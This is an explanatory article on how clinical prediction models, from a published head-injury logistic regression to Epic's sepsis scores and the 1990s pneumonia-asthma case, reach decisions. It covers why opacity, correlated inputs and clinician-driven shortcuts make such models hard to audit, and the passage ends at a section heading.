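# Opaque machine-learning models in clinical decisions and the limits of judging them by patient outcomes

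## How a clinical model turns patient data into a decision

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate something, such as whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, whether a ward patient will need intensive care tonight, or whether a discharged patient will return within a month. Doctors have used simple versions on paper for decades. In machine learning, a computer sets the numbers in the formula by fitting them to the records of past patients, and the formula can be far too large to use on paper. About seven in ten US hospitals reported in 2024 that they ran predictive models inside their electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts.

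Some clinical models are short enough for a doctor to check line by line. Many others are opaque, meaning that the people who use or oversee them cannot tell how they get from a patient's data to an output. Hospitals then tend to judge these models by patient outcomes instead. How reliable this is depends on what the models compute and what staff do with the result.

### A patient with a head injury

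A hypothetical 56-year-old woman fell on the stairs, passed out briefly and has since vomited. An emergency doctor has to decide whether to send her for a CT scan of the head. A missed bleed could kill her, but most people in her position have no injury inside the skull, and a scan takes time, costs money and exposes her to radiation.

One published model for this decision is a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no event. *Prediction of intracranial findings on CT-scans by alternative modelling techniques* (2011) lists every number in the model. It has thirteen inputs, each with one or more weights, which are numbers learned from data that set how strongly the input affects the output. A skull fracture has a weight of 2.34 and a seizure has a weight of 0.84. The computer multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results to a constant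 of −4.77. Absent findings count as zero, so only a few inputs affect this patient's total.

| Input | Her value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −4.77 |
| Age, in decades above 16 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Injury from a fall | 1 (yes) | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Loss of consciousness | 1 (yes) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Vomiting | 1 (yes) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Weighted sum | | | −2.06 |

A second formula turns the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

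risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum)) = 1 / (1 + e^2.06) ≈ 0.11

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The woman's risk score, the model's estimate of how likely the event is for her, is 11%.

The weights act on the odds, which are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. Raising e to the power of a weight gives the factor by which that input multiplies the odds. *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7* (2026) gives the example of a model in which age has a weight of 0.05, so each extra year multiplies the odds of death by 1.05. In the head-injury model, vomiting multiplies the odds by about 2.4. The woman's risk would be 5% if she had not vomited, and 57% if she had a skull fracture as well as vomiting. Anyone with the list and a calculator can work out these risks for any patient.

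To turn the patient's 11% risk into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, the risk at or above which staff act. If this hospital scans at 10% (an invented figure, and a real department might well go lower), she gets a scan. If the triage nurse had forgotten to record her vomiting, her estimated risk would have fallen below 10% and staff would have sent her home.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that choosing a threshold is a medical judgement. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for every true case, and one of 5% means accepting up to nineteen. When they consulted clinicians from several countries about how aggressively to operate on ovarian tumours, the acceptable thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. At a threshold of 40%, the woman from the stairs would go home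 too, even though the model's weights and her score would be unchanged.

### Models with no single weight for age

Age has a single weight in the head-injury model, so ten more years add 0.17 to the sum for every patient. A neural network also multiplies inputs by weights and adds them up, but in several rounds. The first round produces a set of intermediate values. The network then applies a nonlinear function to each value, such as replacing negatives with zero, and feeds the results into the next round.

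A toy network shows what this does to age. It has two inputs, age in decades above 16 and vomiting (1 or 0), and two intermediate quantities:

- first = 0.3 × age + 1 × vomiting − 2
- second = 0.2 × age − 1 × vomiting

Negative values become zero, and the final sum is 0.9 × first − 0.5 × second. Ten more years of age raise the final sum by 0.27 for a 56-year-old who has vomited, but lower it by 0.10 for one who has not. Even in this network, which has only six weights and a constant, the effect of age depends on the patient's other inputs. Networks that analyse scans can have millions of weights, and their inputs are the brightness values of single pixels, none of which corresponds to anything a doctor would name.

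Many hospital models fall between these two. Epic, a leading US vendor of electronic records, sells a model that predicts sepsis, the organ damage that can follow an infection. Version 1 was a logistic regression. Version 2 uses boosted decision trees, which are many small flowcharts of yes-or-no questions about the patient. Each flowchart ends in a number, and the model adds these numbers together. Version 2 uses 66 inputs, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, counts logistic regression and decision trees as explainable by design and neural networks as opaque. A model that combines many trees is harder to classify, because the same input can appear in many of them, next to different questions each time.

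A large language model is a neural network, typically with billions of weights, that has learned to predict the next piece of text by training on an enormous body of writing, most of it unrelated to any hospital's patients. To process a doctor's free-text note, the software cuts the text into word fragments, turns each fragment into a long list of numbers and recalculates those lists layer by layer, mixing in the numbers of the surrounding fragments. The model has no separate input for age, but "56F", "retired early" or a remark about grandchildren in the note could shift the output. The word "vomiting" has to count one way in "vomiting since noon" and the opposite way in "denies vomiting", and the whole calculation produces that difference.

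### Target, discrimination and calibration

Developers train every model of this kind to predict a recorded quantity, called its target. The head-injury model's target is a finding on a CT scan, which is fairly concrete. "Deterioration" on a ward is less concrete, so developers choose recorded events to stand in for it. eCARTv5, a boosted-tree warning score, predicts transfer to intensive care or death within 24 hours, as *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (2025) describes. Epic's deterioration index also predicts resuscitation calls and calls to the rapid response team, a group of nurses, respiratory therapists and doctors who come to unstable patients outside intensive care. Several of these events happen only if a staff member decides they should.

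The choice of definition considerably changes how many encounters count as sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 of Epic's model silently on 198,494 hospital encounters and compared its scores with three official definitions of sepsis. The share of encounters that involved sepsis was 2.9% under the definition common in research, 2.0% under one for public-health surveillance, and 1.2% under the one used for US hospital quality reporting.

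Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the event above those who do not. Suppose five people come in with head injuries and two turn out to have a bleed. The model gave the two with a bleed risks of 40% and 10%, and the other three 20%, 5% and 2%. Pairing each patient who has a bleed with each who does not gives six pairs, and in five of them the patient with the bleed has the higher predicted risk. Five out of six, or 0.83, is the area under the curve (AUC), the usual measure of discrimination. Random ranking would score about 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. In Dutta and colleagues' comparison, the same scores had an AUC of 0.89, 0.94 or 0.85 depending on the definition of sepsis.

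Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the observed frequency of the event. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about ten should have the event. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing every risk by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged. The five head-injury patients would stay in the same order, but the highest risk among them would be 0.4%, and a hospital with a 10% threshold would scan none of them.

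Some commercial scores are not meant to be probabilities. Epic's sepsis score runs from 0 to 100 and looks like a percentage, but Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Each health system therefore has to find its own threshold. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 in four US health systems, each of which had first tuned it to its own past patients. Version 2 was by then in use at 731 hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. At thresholds set to catch that share of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

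A higher alert threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Epic's deterioration index in which raising the threshold from 41 to 54 increased the share of alerts that were correct from 6% to 14%. The change also reduced the share of deteriorating patients who triggered an alert from 50% to 24%.

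### Who acts on the output

*Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes each step from patient data to decision at one 605-bed US hospital. Epic's deterioration index, a logistic regression, combined 31 measurements on each patient into a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The hospital first tried it on 6,232 stays, of which 152 involved an unplanned intensive-care transfer or a rapid response call. The AUC was 0.70. At a threshold of 65, about one in five flagged patients had such an event in the next 6 to 18 hours, and the flags picked up about one in five of the events.

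The designers thought this discrimination was too weak to show staff the score itself, because a doctor might assume that a patient scoring 90 was in more danger than one scoring 70. Staff instead got a flag beside the patient's name, a banner in the chart and a phone alert, and were told that flagged patients had a 1 in 5 chance of needing the rapid response team or intensive care. The doctor, or in a later phase the nurse, first judged whether the alert made sense. The team then met briefly to agree on the likely cause, any changes in care and what to do if the patient got worse.

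Alerts like this one are the most familiar kind of clinical model, but not all warning scores are learned from data. Hospitals across NHS England use NEWS2, for which experts chose the inputs; it relies on vital signs and leaves out age and blood tests, as *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) notes. Learned scores don't always perform better. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared scores on 362,926 patient encounters. The boosted-tree model eCART came first, but NEWS, the predecessor of NEWS2, beat two other AI scores, including Epic's index.

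An alert's effect depends on who receives it and whether they have to respond. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) reports a trial of software that predicts cardiac arrest on general wards. Staff could choose whether to review the alerts, and they reassessed or treated 48% of the 2,906 flagged patients within a day. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) reviews a randomised project that paired a sepsis flag with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3.

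*A decade of review in global regulation and research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the AI devices US regulators have authorised are software that analyses images, and that in China the main uses include finding lung nodules and bleeding in the brain. The software typically marks the image or moves it up the reading queue, and a radiologist still writes the report. A second model might analyse the scan of the woman from the stairs, minutes after the first model's output led to her being sent to the scanner.

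Allocation scores rank patients for scarce resources. In US liver transplantation, a formula called MELD, based largely on blood tests, orders the waiting list by the risk of death without a transplant. Allocation rules use that order to determine who is offered an organ, and a transplant team accepts or declines each offer. Care managers can use scores for readmission or death within a year in a similar way, though less strictly, to decide whom to call after discharge or who should be offered a talk about palliative care. Patel and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.70 for Epic's readmission model in outside tests.

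Language-model assistants are newer. HIT Consultant (2026) describes one common type, which drafts replies inside the record system for clinicians to review. It also cites a Deloitte survey in which about 30% of health systems ran generative AI at scale in some areas and 2% ran it across the whole organisation. A draft reply has no threshold and often no risk score, so neither AUC nor calibration applies to it directly, and the safeguard is the clinician who reads the draft before sending it.

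People can also ignore a good model. Hildt recounts a trial in Copenhagen in which software analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to probable cardiac arrests. The software recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and sooner, but dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who worked without them.

### Inspecting the weights or watching the patients

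A hospital can check whether a model is harming people by inspecting how the model weighs data or by tracking what happens to patients (outcome monitoring).

A reader can inspect the head-injury model in a minute. Coumarins, a class of blood-thinning drug, have a weight of 0.87, so the estimated risk goes up for patients who take them, as any emergency doctor would expect. If the weight had been listed as −0.87, a reader could have objected before the hospital used the model to send anyone home. Inspecting a larger model this well would require access to its weights and inputs, which a vendor may not grant. It would also require an accurate explanation of the calculation that is short enough for a person to follow. And the reviewer would have to know how much each input should count. A cardiologist might learn exactly how much a model adds to the estimated risk for a given blood result and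 not know whether that is too much.

Outcome monitoring requires none of this, but it does require a record of patients' outcomes, which can be missing for those sent home after a low score. The scan will show whether the woman from the stairs has a bleed. If her score had been 5%, she would have gone home, and the hospital would have learned of a bleed only if she came back or someone followed up with her. Monitoring also requires enough patients to distinguish harm from chance, and their outcomes must be known soon enough to protect later patients.

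The hardest part of judging a model by patient outcomes is estimating what would have happened to the same patient under the decision that staff did not take. Nobody can observe this for an individual, so evaluators compare groups. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) did so for 9,938 patients at one academic hospital in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. Exposure to a deterioration model and the staff response built around it was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point lower risk of a rapid response call, intensive-care transfer or cardiac arrest. This figure covers the model and the staff response together, so it provides little evidence about whether the model's weights are sound.

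Someone must also decide which outcomes count. CONCERN is a warning system that uses patterns in how nurses watch and chart their patients. In a randomised trial, according to Columbia DBMI's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, patients whose care teams had it had a 35.6% lower risk of death and a 24.9% higher risk of unanticipated transfer to intensive care. The extra transfers may have saved lives. But eCARTv5 and Epic's index both treat a transfer as a bad event, and a hospital that tracked only transfers would have concluded that CONCERN was doing harm.

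## What makes a model's weights opaque

Hospital staff can fail to understand a model for unrelated reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* distinguishes three forms of opacity, which come from deliberate secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and the nature and scale of machine learning. That article is about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, but Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) apply the same division to medicine in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*.

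### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

Even a very simple model can be opaque if its owner keeps it secret. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model was a logistic regression, but a doctor without its list of weights could not check it as a reader can check the head-injury model. Publishing the list would make that check possible.

Opacity that comes from a lack of expertise depends on the reader, so the same model can be clear to its developers but opaque to everyone on the ward. A nurse who has never seen a logistic regression might take the 0.88 for vomiting to mean an 88% risk, a mistake a statistician could quickly correct. Hatherley and colleagues point out that a doctor may learn almost nothing from an explanation written for computer scientists, and that one simple enough for patients may also be of little use to the doctor.

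Complexity can make a model opaque even when the vendor has disclosed every weight and the hospital has hired a good statistician with months to study them. The statistician could fully explain a logistic regression under these conditions. With a large neural network, the statistician can repeat any calculation exactly and still be unable to explain, in terms a person could follow, why one patient scored higher than another. Hatherley and colleagues describe a mismatch between human reasoning and mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions, which can prevent even a system's designers from understanding it. Attribution methods estimate how much each input contributed to one output, but they only approximate the calculation.

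These problems often occur together. For example, version 2 of Epic's sepsis model is a commercial product built from many decision trees, and most people who see its alerts are not statisticians.

A fourth difficulty is that even a competent reader can misinterpret the weights of a short, public model, such as MELD, the US liver-allocation score, or the head-injury model. A weight summarises how past patients fared under the care they received, but readers can easily mistake it for the effect of a finding on any patient, whatever the care. The best-known example concerns asthma.

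### The pneumonia project

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely recover at home. Hospital care cost many times more than home care, and patients with mild pneumonia would usually be more comfortable at home. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) described the ideal model as one that used a few key findings and that a doctor could work out on paper.

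In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 US hospitals in the late 1980s. About 11% of them died in hospital. The researchers fitted eight kinds of model to 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. One model was a logistic regression. Another found the 400 past patients most similar to a new one and counted how many had died. A third was a neural network with about 600 weights. These would fit on a few sheets of paper, but the researchers wrote that it was difficult to inspect such a network to see what it had learned.

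Each model picked the patients it rated most likely to survive, and the researchers counted the deaths among them. When the models picked about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those picked died. The eight models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other whether they picked 10% or 60% of the patients.

A second dataset covered 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, Nova Scotia, including some whom doctors had treated at home. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, used a broader target, which they called a dire outcome: death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for problems such as respiratory failure or shock. They compared eleven models on 686 test patients. The AUCs of five of them were:

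| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Neural network that also learned related outcomes, such as length of stay | 0.863 |
| Standard neural network | 0.854 |
| Simple Bayes, which treats each finding as separate evidence | 0.854 |
| Learned rules | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.774 |

Later accounts of the project often overstate the performance lost by using a readable model, because they quote the gap between 0.86 and 0.77. The logistic regression had scored 0.829 when the researchers trained it on 800 patients, and it fell to 0.774 when they doubled that number, possibly because of how they selected its inputs. The learned rules, which people could also read, were not significantly worse than the best network.

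A typical rule from the first dataset classed a patient as low risk if they were under 23 and their blood oxygen was above a set level. Caruana, who had worked on the neural networks, reports in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the rule learner also produced a stranger rule, that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

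The doctors on the project regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but they concluded that pneumonia patients with asthma probably did die less often than other pneumonia patients. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and tend to seek help early. When they arrived with pneumonia, doctors treated them as high-risk and often sent them straight to intensive care. This worked so well that it more than offset the added risk from asthma.

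None of the 46 inputs recorded this treatment. They covered the patient's history, examination, blood tests and chest X-ray on admission, so any model fitted to them could only link the good survival to asthma itself. If a hospital had used such a model to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that had helped patients with asthma survive.

In 1997, Cooper and colleagues assumed that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. They could not test this because their records covered only inpatients, and they judged it unethical to assign severely ill patients to home or hospital at random. Their 2005 analysis needed a similar assumption. Its best network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, but doctors had hospitalized 132 of those 394. Cooper and colleagues assumed that these 132 would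 have fared the same at home, and estimated that the model could save about $1.5 billion a year across US emergency departments. They stressed that the estimate was preliminary.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) lists several ways the team could have corrected how the neural network handled asthma, such as removing the asthma input or retraining without asthmatic patients. The team chose logistic regression instead because the network might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment, and the network might have learned to rate them as low risk. The rule-based model had exposed the asthma pattern because people could read its rules, but nobody could check the network for other such patterns. The logistic regression model had also learned a negative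 weight for asthma, but someone could simply change that weight.

The 1995 and 1997 papers list asthma as an input but don't print the asthma rule, so the description of it comes from Caruana's later accounts. The doctors' explanation was a judgement that nobody tested against treatment records. The pattern itself is better supported, because Caruana and colleagues found it again in the same data two decades later.

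### A model that doctors can read and edit

Caruana and colleagues used a generalised additive model, which replaces the single weight for an input with a curve. In the pneumonia model, the curve for age contributes about −0.25 to the sum for patients under 50, 0 at around 70, and about +0.35 from the mid-80s. Increasing age from 45 to 86 therefore multiplies the odds of death by about 1.8. The rest of the calculation is the same as in a logistic regression, and a reader can look at each curve separately.

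Some effects depend on two inputs together. For instance, cancer raised the estimated risk most in the youngest adults. The researchers used a computer to select ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs and plot each as a small colour-coded map. With the 46 curves, these maps gave the model 56 terms. Its AUC for predicting death was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for boosted trees, so on this dataset the readable model distinguished patients who died from those who survived at least as well as the other two.

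Asthma lowered the estimated risk, as it had in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, and recommended investigating before anyone used the model. An expert can correct a term by deleting it or redrawing it, for example so that asthma raises the risk.

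Other curves reflected how hospitals had kept their records. The heart-rate value was zero for 91% of patients because the database used zero both for a normal value and for one missing from the chart. The same coding makes it hard to interpret the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. A value of zero lowered the estimated risk, which Caruana and colleagues took as a sign that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. But a zero could also mean that the test had been done and was normal, and the data cannot show which explanation is right, even though the curve itself is fully visible.

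Whether a term is wrong also depends on what the model is for. Caruana notes that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care would want to keep the asthma term because it makes the forecast more accurate. A hospital choosing whom to admit would have to change it. He told the North Carolina Medical Journal that every model ever trained on medical data had learned about half a dozen things that were wrong for its intended use. This claim rests on one researcher's experience rather than a count, but the pneumonia data alone supplied several examples.

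Reading every term becomes impractical as a model grows. Caruana and colleagues built an additive model of hospital readmission within 30 days, using 3,956 inputs for each of 195,901 patients. The model had 4,456 terms, and they illustrated it with the six largest contributions for each of three patients. A doctor could follow each of those contributions but could easily miss a harmful term that affected other patients.

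Researchers have recently tried to keep models small even when the information is in free text. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) presents a system in which AI agents read clinical notes, propose inputs and fit a model that doctors could use with mental arithmetic or a quick look at the chart. Clinicians review the proposals, because an agent working alone may choose inputs that are too crude or that doctors would not find credible. The paper's example is smoking, which could mean that the patient smokes now, used to smoke or is trying to quit. Even in a short model, a weight for "smoking" would be easy to misread unless someone had specified which of these it meant.

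### Deleting a term when other inputs carry the same information

Caruana warns that removing asthma from the data and retraining the model does not solve the asthma problem. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose a hospital has treated 10,000 pneumonia patients. Extra care kept deaths among the 1,000 with asthma to 50 (5%), while 990 of the 9,000 without asthma died (11%). Wheezing has no effect of its own on survival, but 800 of the patients with asthma wheezed and only 900 of the others did. If the hospital removed the asthma input and retrained the model, the model would treat wheezing as a good sign, because 139 of the 1,700 patients who wheezed died (8.2%), compared with 901 of the 8,300 who did not wheeze (10.9%). The error would now be attached to an input that nobody had thought to check, and it would also affect the 900 wheezing patients without asthma, who never received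 the extra care.

Caruana advises keeping the suspect input while training the model and editing its term afterwards. In the invented hospital, the asthma term would then account for the whole pattern, and wheezing would get a weight of zero. With the asthma term deleted, the model would predict the same 11% risk for patients with asthma as for everyone else. That is still too low if asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous without intensive care, and the right number could not be estimated from these records. In the interview, Caruana describes a hospital that gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with certain kinds of heart disease. Its records include none of these patients without aspirin, so no model trained on them could estimate the effect of skipping it. A corrected weight has to come from medical knowledge or other data.

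Editing after training is less reliable when two inputs are nearly interchangeable. Blood urea and creatinine both rise when the kidneys fail. Suppose a hospital grades each test from 0 (normal) to 3 (very high), and in all its past patients the two grades were the same. Four models use the same constant, −4, and different weights:

| Weight for urea | Weight for creatinine | Risk if both are 2 | Risk if urea is 3 and creatinine is 0 |
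|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12% | 27% |
| 0 | 1 | 12% | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12% | 7.6% |
| 3 | −2 | 12% | 99% |

All four models give every past patient the same risk, so their AUC and calibration are identical and no test on the old records could show which is best. A new patient might have raised urea but normal creatinine, perhaps because of bleeding in the gut. With a threshold of 10%, two models would flag her and two would not. Many training methods penalise large weights and would settle on weights of 0.5 and 0.5, but the penalty is a mathematical convenience and is not based on evidence about kidneys.

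In real records the tests would occasionally diverge, and the patients for whom they did would provide some evidence about the weights. But there would be so few of these patients that the wrong model could easily look better by chance.

In *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) gives a simpler version of the problem, in which one input appears twice in the sum. A patient then gets the same prediction whether the two weights are 10 and 0, 5 and 5, or 100 and −90. If the inputs are two separate blood tests, the predictions differ, but only for patients unlike those in the records.

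The table also shows how a sensible-looking edit can go wrong. A reviewer might well delete creatinine from the last model because its weight of −2 seems to mean that failing kidneys protect the patient. The deletion would raise the predicted risk for a patient with both tests at 2 from 12% to 88%. Deleting creatinine from the model with two weights of 0.5 would lower the same patient's predicted risk to 5%, below the threshold. In the model that gives creatinine no weight, the deletion would change nothing.

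Caruana and colleagues centre each term on zero, so deleting one leaves the average sum across the training patients unchanged, but it can still change the risk predicted for an individual patient with two high tests. They also caution that adding or removing an input and retraining will change the curves for correlated inputs. A reviewer who wants to delete a term therefore needs to know which other inputs carry the same information, and should compare patients' risks before and after the edit. In the pneumonia model, asthma and chronic lung disease may partly describe the same kind of patient, and editing one term would leave the other in place.

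The 1997 comparison provides evidence that models with similar accuracy can fail different people. The researchers looked at five of the eight models, each set to pick the 40% of patients it predicted were most likely to survive. Between them, the models picked 53 patients who died. Only 7 of these patients were picked by all five models, and 21 were each picked by only one, so a hospital's choice of model would have affected which patients were misjudged, without the hospital knowing it. The researchers had 4,352 patients, but estimated that they would need between about 27,000 and 2.6 million, depending on the comparison, to establish that logistic regression was more or less accurate than one of the other models.

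### When a model picks up clinicians' suspicions

Some inputs reflect the staff's judgment as much as the patient's condition. Two ward patients may have the same pulse, temperature and blood pressure, but a doctor thinks one of them looks grey and orders a lactate test, as doctors often do when they suspect sepsis. If the model counts test orders, that patient's score can rise before the laboratory has received the blood. The resulting alert may be correct, but it repeats what the doctor already suspected.

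Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, distinguish this from data leakage, in which developers train or test a model on information that would not have been available when it made its prediction. The lactate order was already in the record at that time, so using it is not leakage. It becomes a problem if a hospital buys the model to warn staff before they suspect anything. The model could also perform worst in hospitals where staff are slow to order tests, and those hospitals may most need an early warning.

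Models can predict a great deal from staff activity. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models used only administrative data and records of what the care team did. Without vital signs, laboratory results or notes, these models performed close to published models that used the full record.

Versions of Epic's sepsis model differ in how well they rank patients before staff begin to act. In a study of an early version, the AUC was 0.62 when researchers counted every prediction made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than random ranking, when they excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment. Across the health systems that tested version 2, the AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and still 0.80 to 0.90 for those made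 before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The updated model could evidently rank patients accurately before staff placed those orders, though doctors may already have been worried without writing it down.

Yang and colleagues advise against reading the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 as the clinicians' share of the model's performance, because an earlier cutoff also changes which patients are included and how common sepsis is among them. Deleting test orders from the inputs would not fully remove the clinicians' suspicion from the data. A worried nurse may take a patient's blood pressure more often, so the vital signs would still reflect some of that suspicion, much as the asthma pattern remained in wheezing.

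A test's predictive value can come from both the result and the doctor's decision to order it. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) proves that a single dataset cannot show how much comes from each, because the records do not show what the results would have been in patients who never had the test. Software has to fill in a value for those missing results, and the choice of value can determine how much appears to come from each source. In the pneumonia database, zeros stood for both normal and missing values, which hid the difference between them.

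Comparing hospitals does not fully solve the problem. Researchers can check whether patients who look the same in the data have the same outcomes at each site. If the outcomes differ, at least one of the researchers' assumptions is false, but the check does not show which one, and it does not show that the patients' biology differs. Researchers could learn more if some wards tested every patient on admission, because the results there would no longer depend on a doctor's suspicion.

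## What audits of a model's weights can show

No single weight in a large neural network corresponds to a rule such as "asthma lowers the risk", so auditors work indirectly. They estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, rerun the model with a fact about the patient changed, or search the network's intermediate values for recognisable concepts. They can also prompt a language model to explain its answer. Some of these methods only require running the model, so a hospital could try them on a product whose vendor keeps the weights secret.

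### Shapley attributions

A Shapley attribution, an idea from game theory, divides the difference between a patient's predicted risk and a baseline risk among the patient's inputs. Suppose a pneumonia model uses only two facts and predicts these risks of death:

| Patient | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither asthma nor over 80 (baseline) | 10% |
| Asthma only | 6% |
| Over 80 only | 30% |
| Both | 20% |

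An 84-year-old man with asthma has a predicted risk of 20%, which is 10 points above the baseline. To divide those 10 points, the software adds his two facts one at a time and records how the risk changes. The changes depend on which fact comes first:

- Asthma first: the risk goes from 10% to 6% (−4), and adding his age takes it to 20% (+14).
- Age first: the risk goes from 10% to 30% (+20), and adding asthma takes it to 20% (−10).

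The attribution for each fact is the average change it produces over the two orders. Asthma gets (−4 − 10) / 2 = −7 points and age gets (14 + 20) / 2 = +17 points, which add up to the 10 points.

These numbers don't fully describe the model, even with only two inputs. A different model that predicted 3% for asthma alone and 27% for age alone would give this man the same attributions. But for a 50-year-old woman with asthma, the first model would predict a risk of 6% and the second 3%. A hospital that admitted patients at a predicted risk of 5% or more would admit her only under the first model.

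The attributions also depend on the baseline. Software often uses the average prediction for a group of patients as the baseline, and fills in any fact it has not yet added with values from that group. If the four kinds of patient in the table were equally common, the baseline would be 16.5%. The man's attributions would then be −4.25 for asthma and +7.75 for age, although neither he nor the model had changed. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. The 46 inputs in the pneumonia database can be present or absent in about 70 trillion combinations, so for many kinds of model the software has to estimate the attributions from a sample of these combinations.

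The −7 for asthma describes how the model uses the word "asthma", and cannot show why patients with asthma survived. Asthma might protect people from dying of pneumonia, or it might bring them faster and more intensive care, as the doctors on the 1990s pneumonia project believed. If both explanations produced the same records, a model would learn the same four risks and the attribution would be −7 either way. Sending patients with asthma home would be reasonable if asthma protected them, but could kill them if they had survived because of the extra care. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may mistake such correlations for causes.

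Inspecting a model sometimes reveals an obvious problem. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, whose developers had given it a large database without first selecting the inputs. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest strongly predicted imminent death. The visits clearly did not cause the deaths, and if a hospital changed when it called a priest, the predictions would change even if patients were just as ill.

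Auditors can also combine attributions from many patients. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* suggests checking whether race, gender or age has a disproportionate influence overall, and whether the inputs that contribute most differ between correct and incorrect predictions. This works only if the variable of concern is an input to the model. In the hypothetical hospital that removed asthma from its data and retrained the model, asthma would have no attribution, and the misleading pattern would appear as a modest contribution from wheezing.

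### Heat maps on scans

A heat map colours the parts of a scan that most affected a network's output. One common type, the saliency map, uses the network's weights to calculate how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. A red patch over the lower left lung shows that those pixels mattered, but not whether the network responded to fluid, the edge of a rib or the way the hospital's scanner renders that area.

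Researchers can test heat maps by comparing them with radiologists' markings. Suppose a radiologist outlines a tumour that covers 100 pixels, and 60 of the map's 100 hottest pixels fall inside the outline. The two areas share 60 of the 140 pixels that fall in either one, an overlap of 43%. High overlap on many scans would be fairly good evidence that the network responds to tumours, but it wouldn't show which features of them the network responds to. Low overlap is harder to interpret, because the network might be using something irrelevant or the map might misrepresent a network that works well. A condition such as heart failure can alter a chest X-ray in several places, so there may be no single correct outline.

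An explanation map can look convincing even when the model has learned nothing. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites an experiment in which explanation methods produced intuitively reassuring results for untrained networks.

Hildt describes a related problem with brain scans. Researchers trained three networks to grade dementia, each with more than 82% accuracy. They then used LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around one prediction, to find the brain regions that mattered. The regions overlapped, but for each network LIME also marked areas that it did not mark for the others. Either the networks had learned to use different parts of the brain or LIME had approximated some of them badly, and the maps alone do not show which.

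A more direct test is to cover part of the image and run the network again. If a network still diagnoses pneumonia with both lungs blacked out, it must be using something else. *Mask of Truth* notes that networks which rely on irrelevant parts of an image can appear more capable than they are and perform poorly on scans from elsewhere.

### Clinicians shown a biased model

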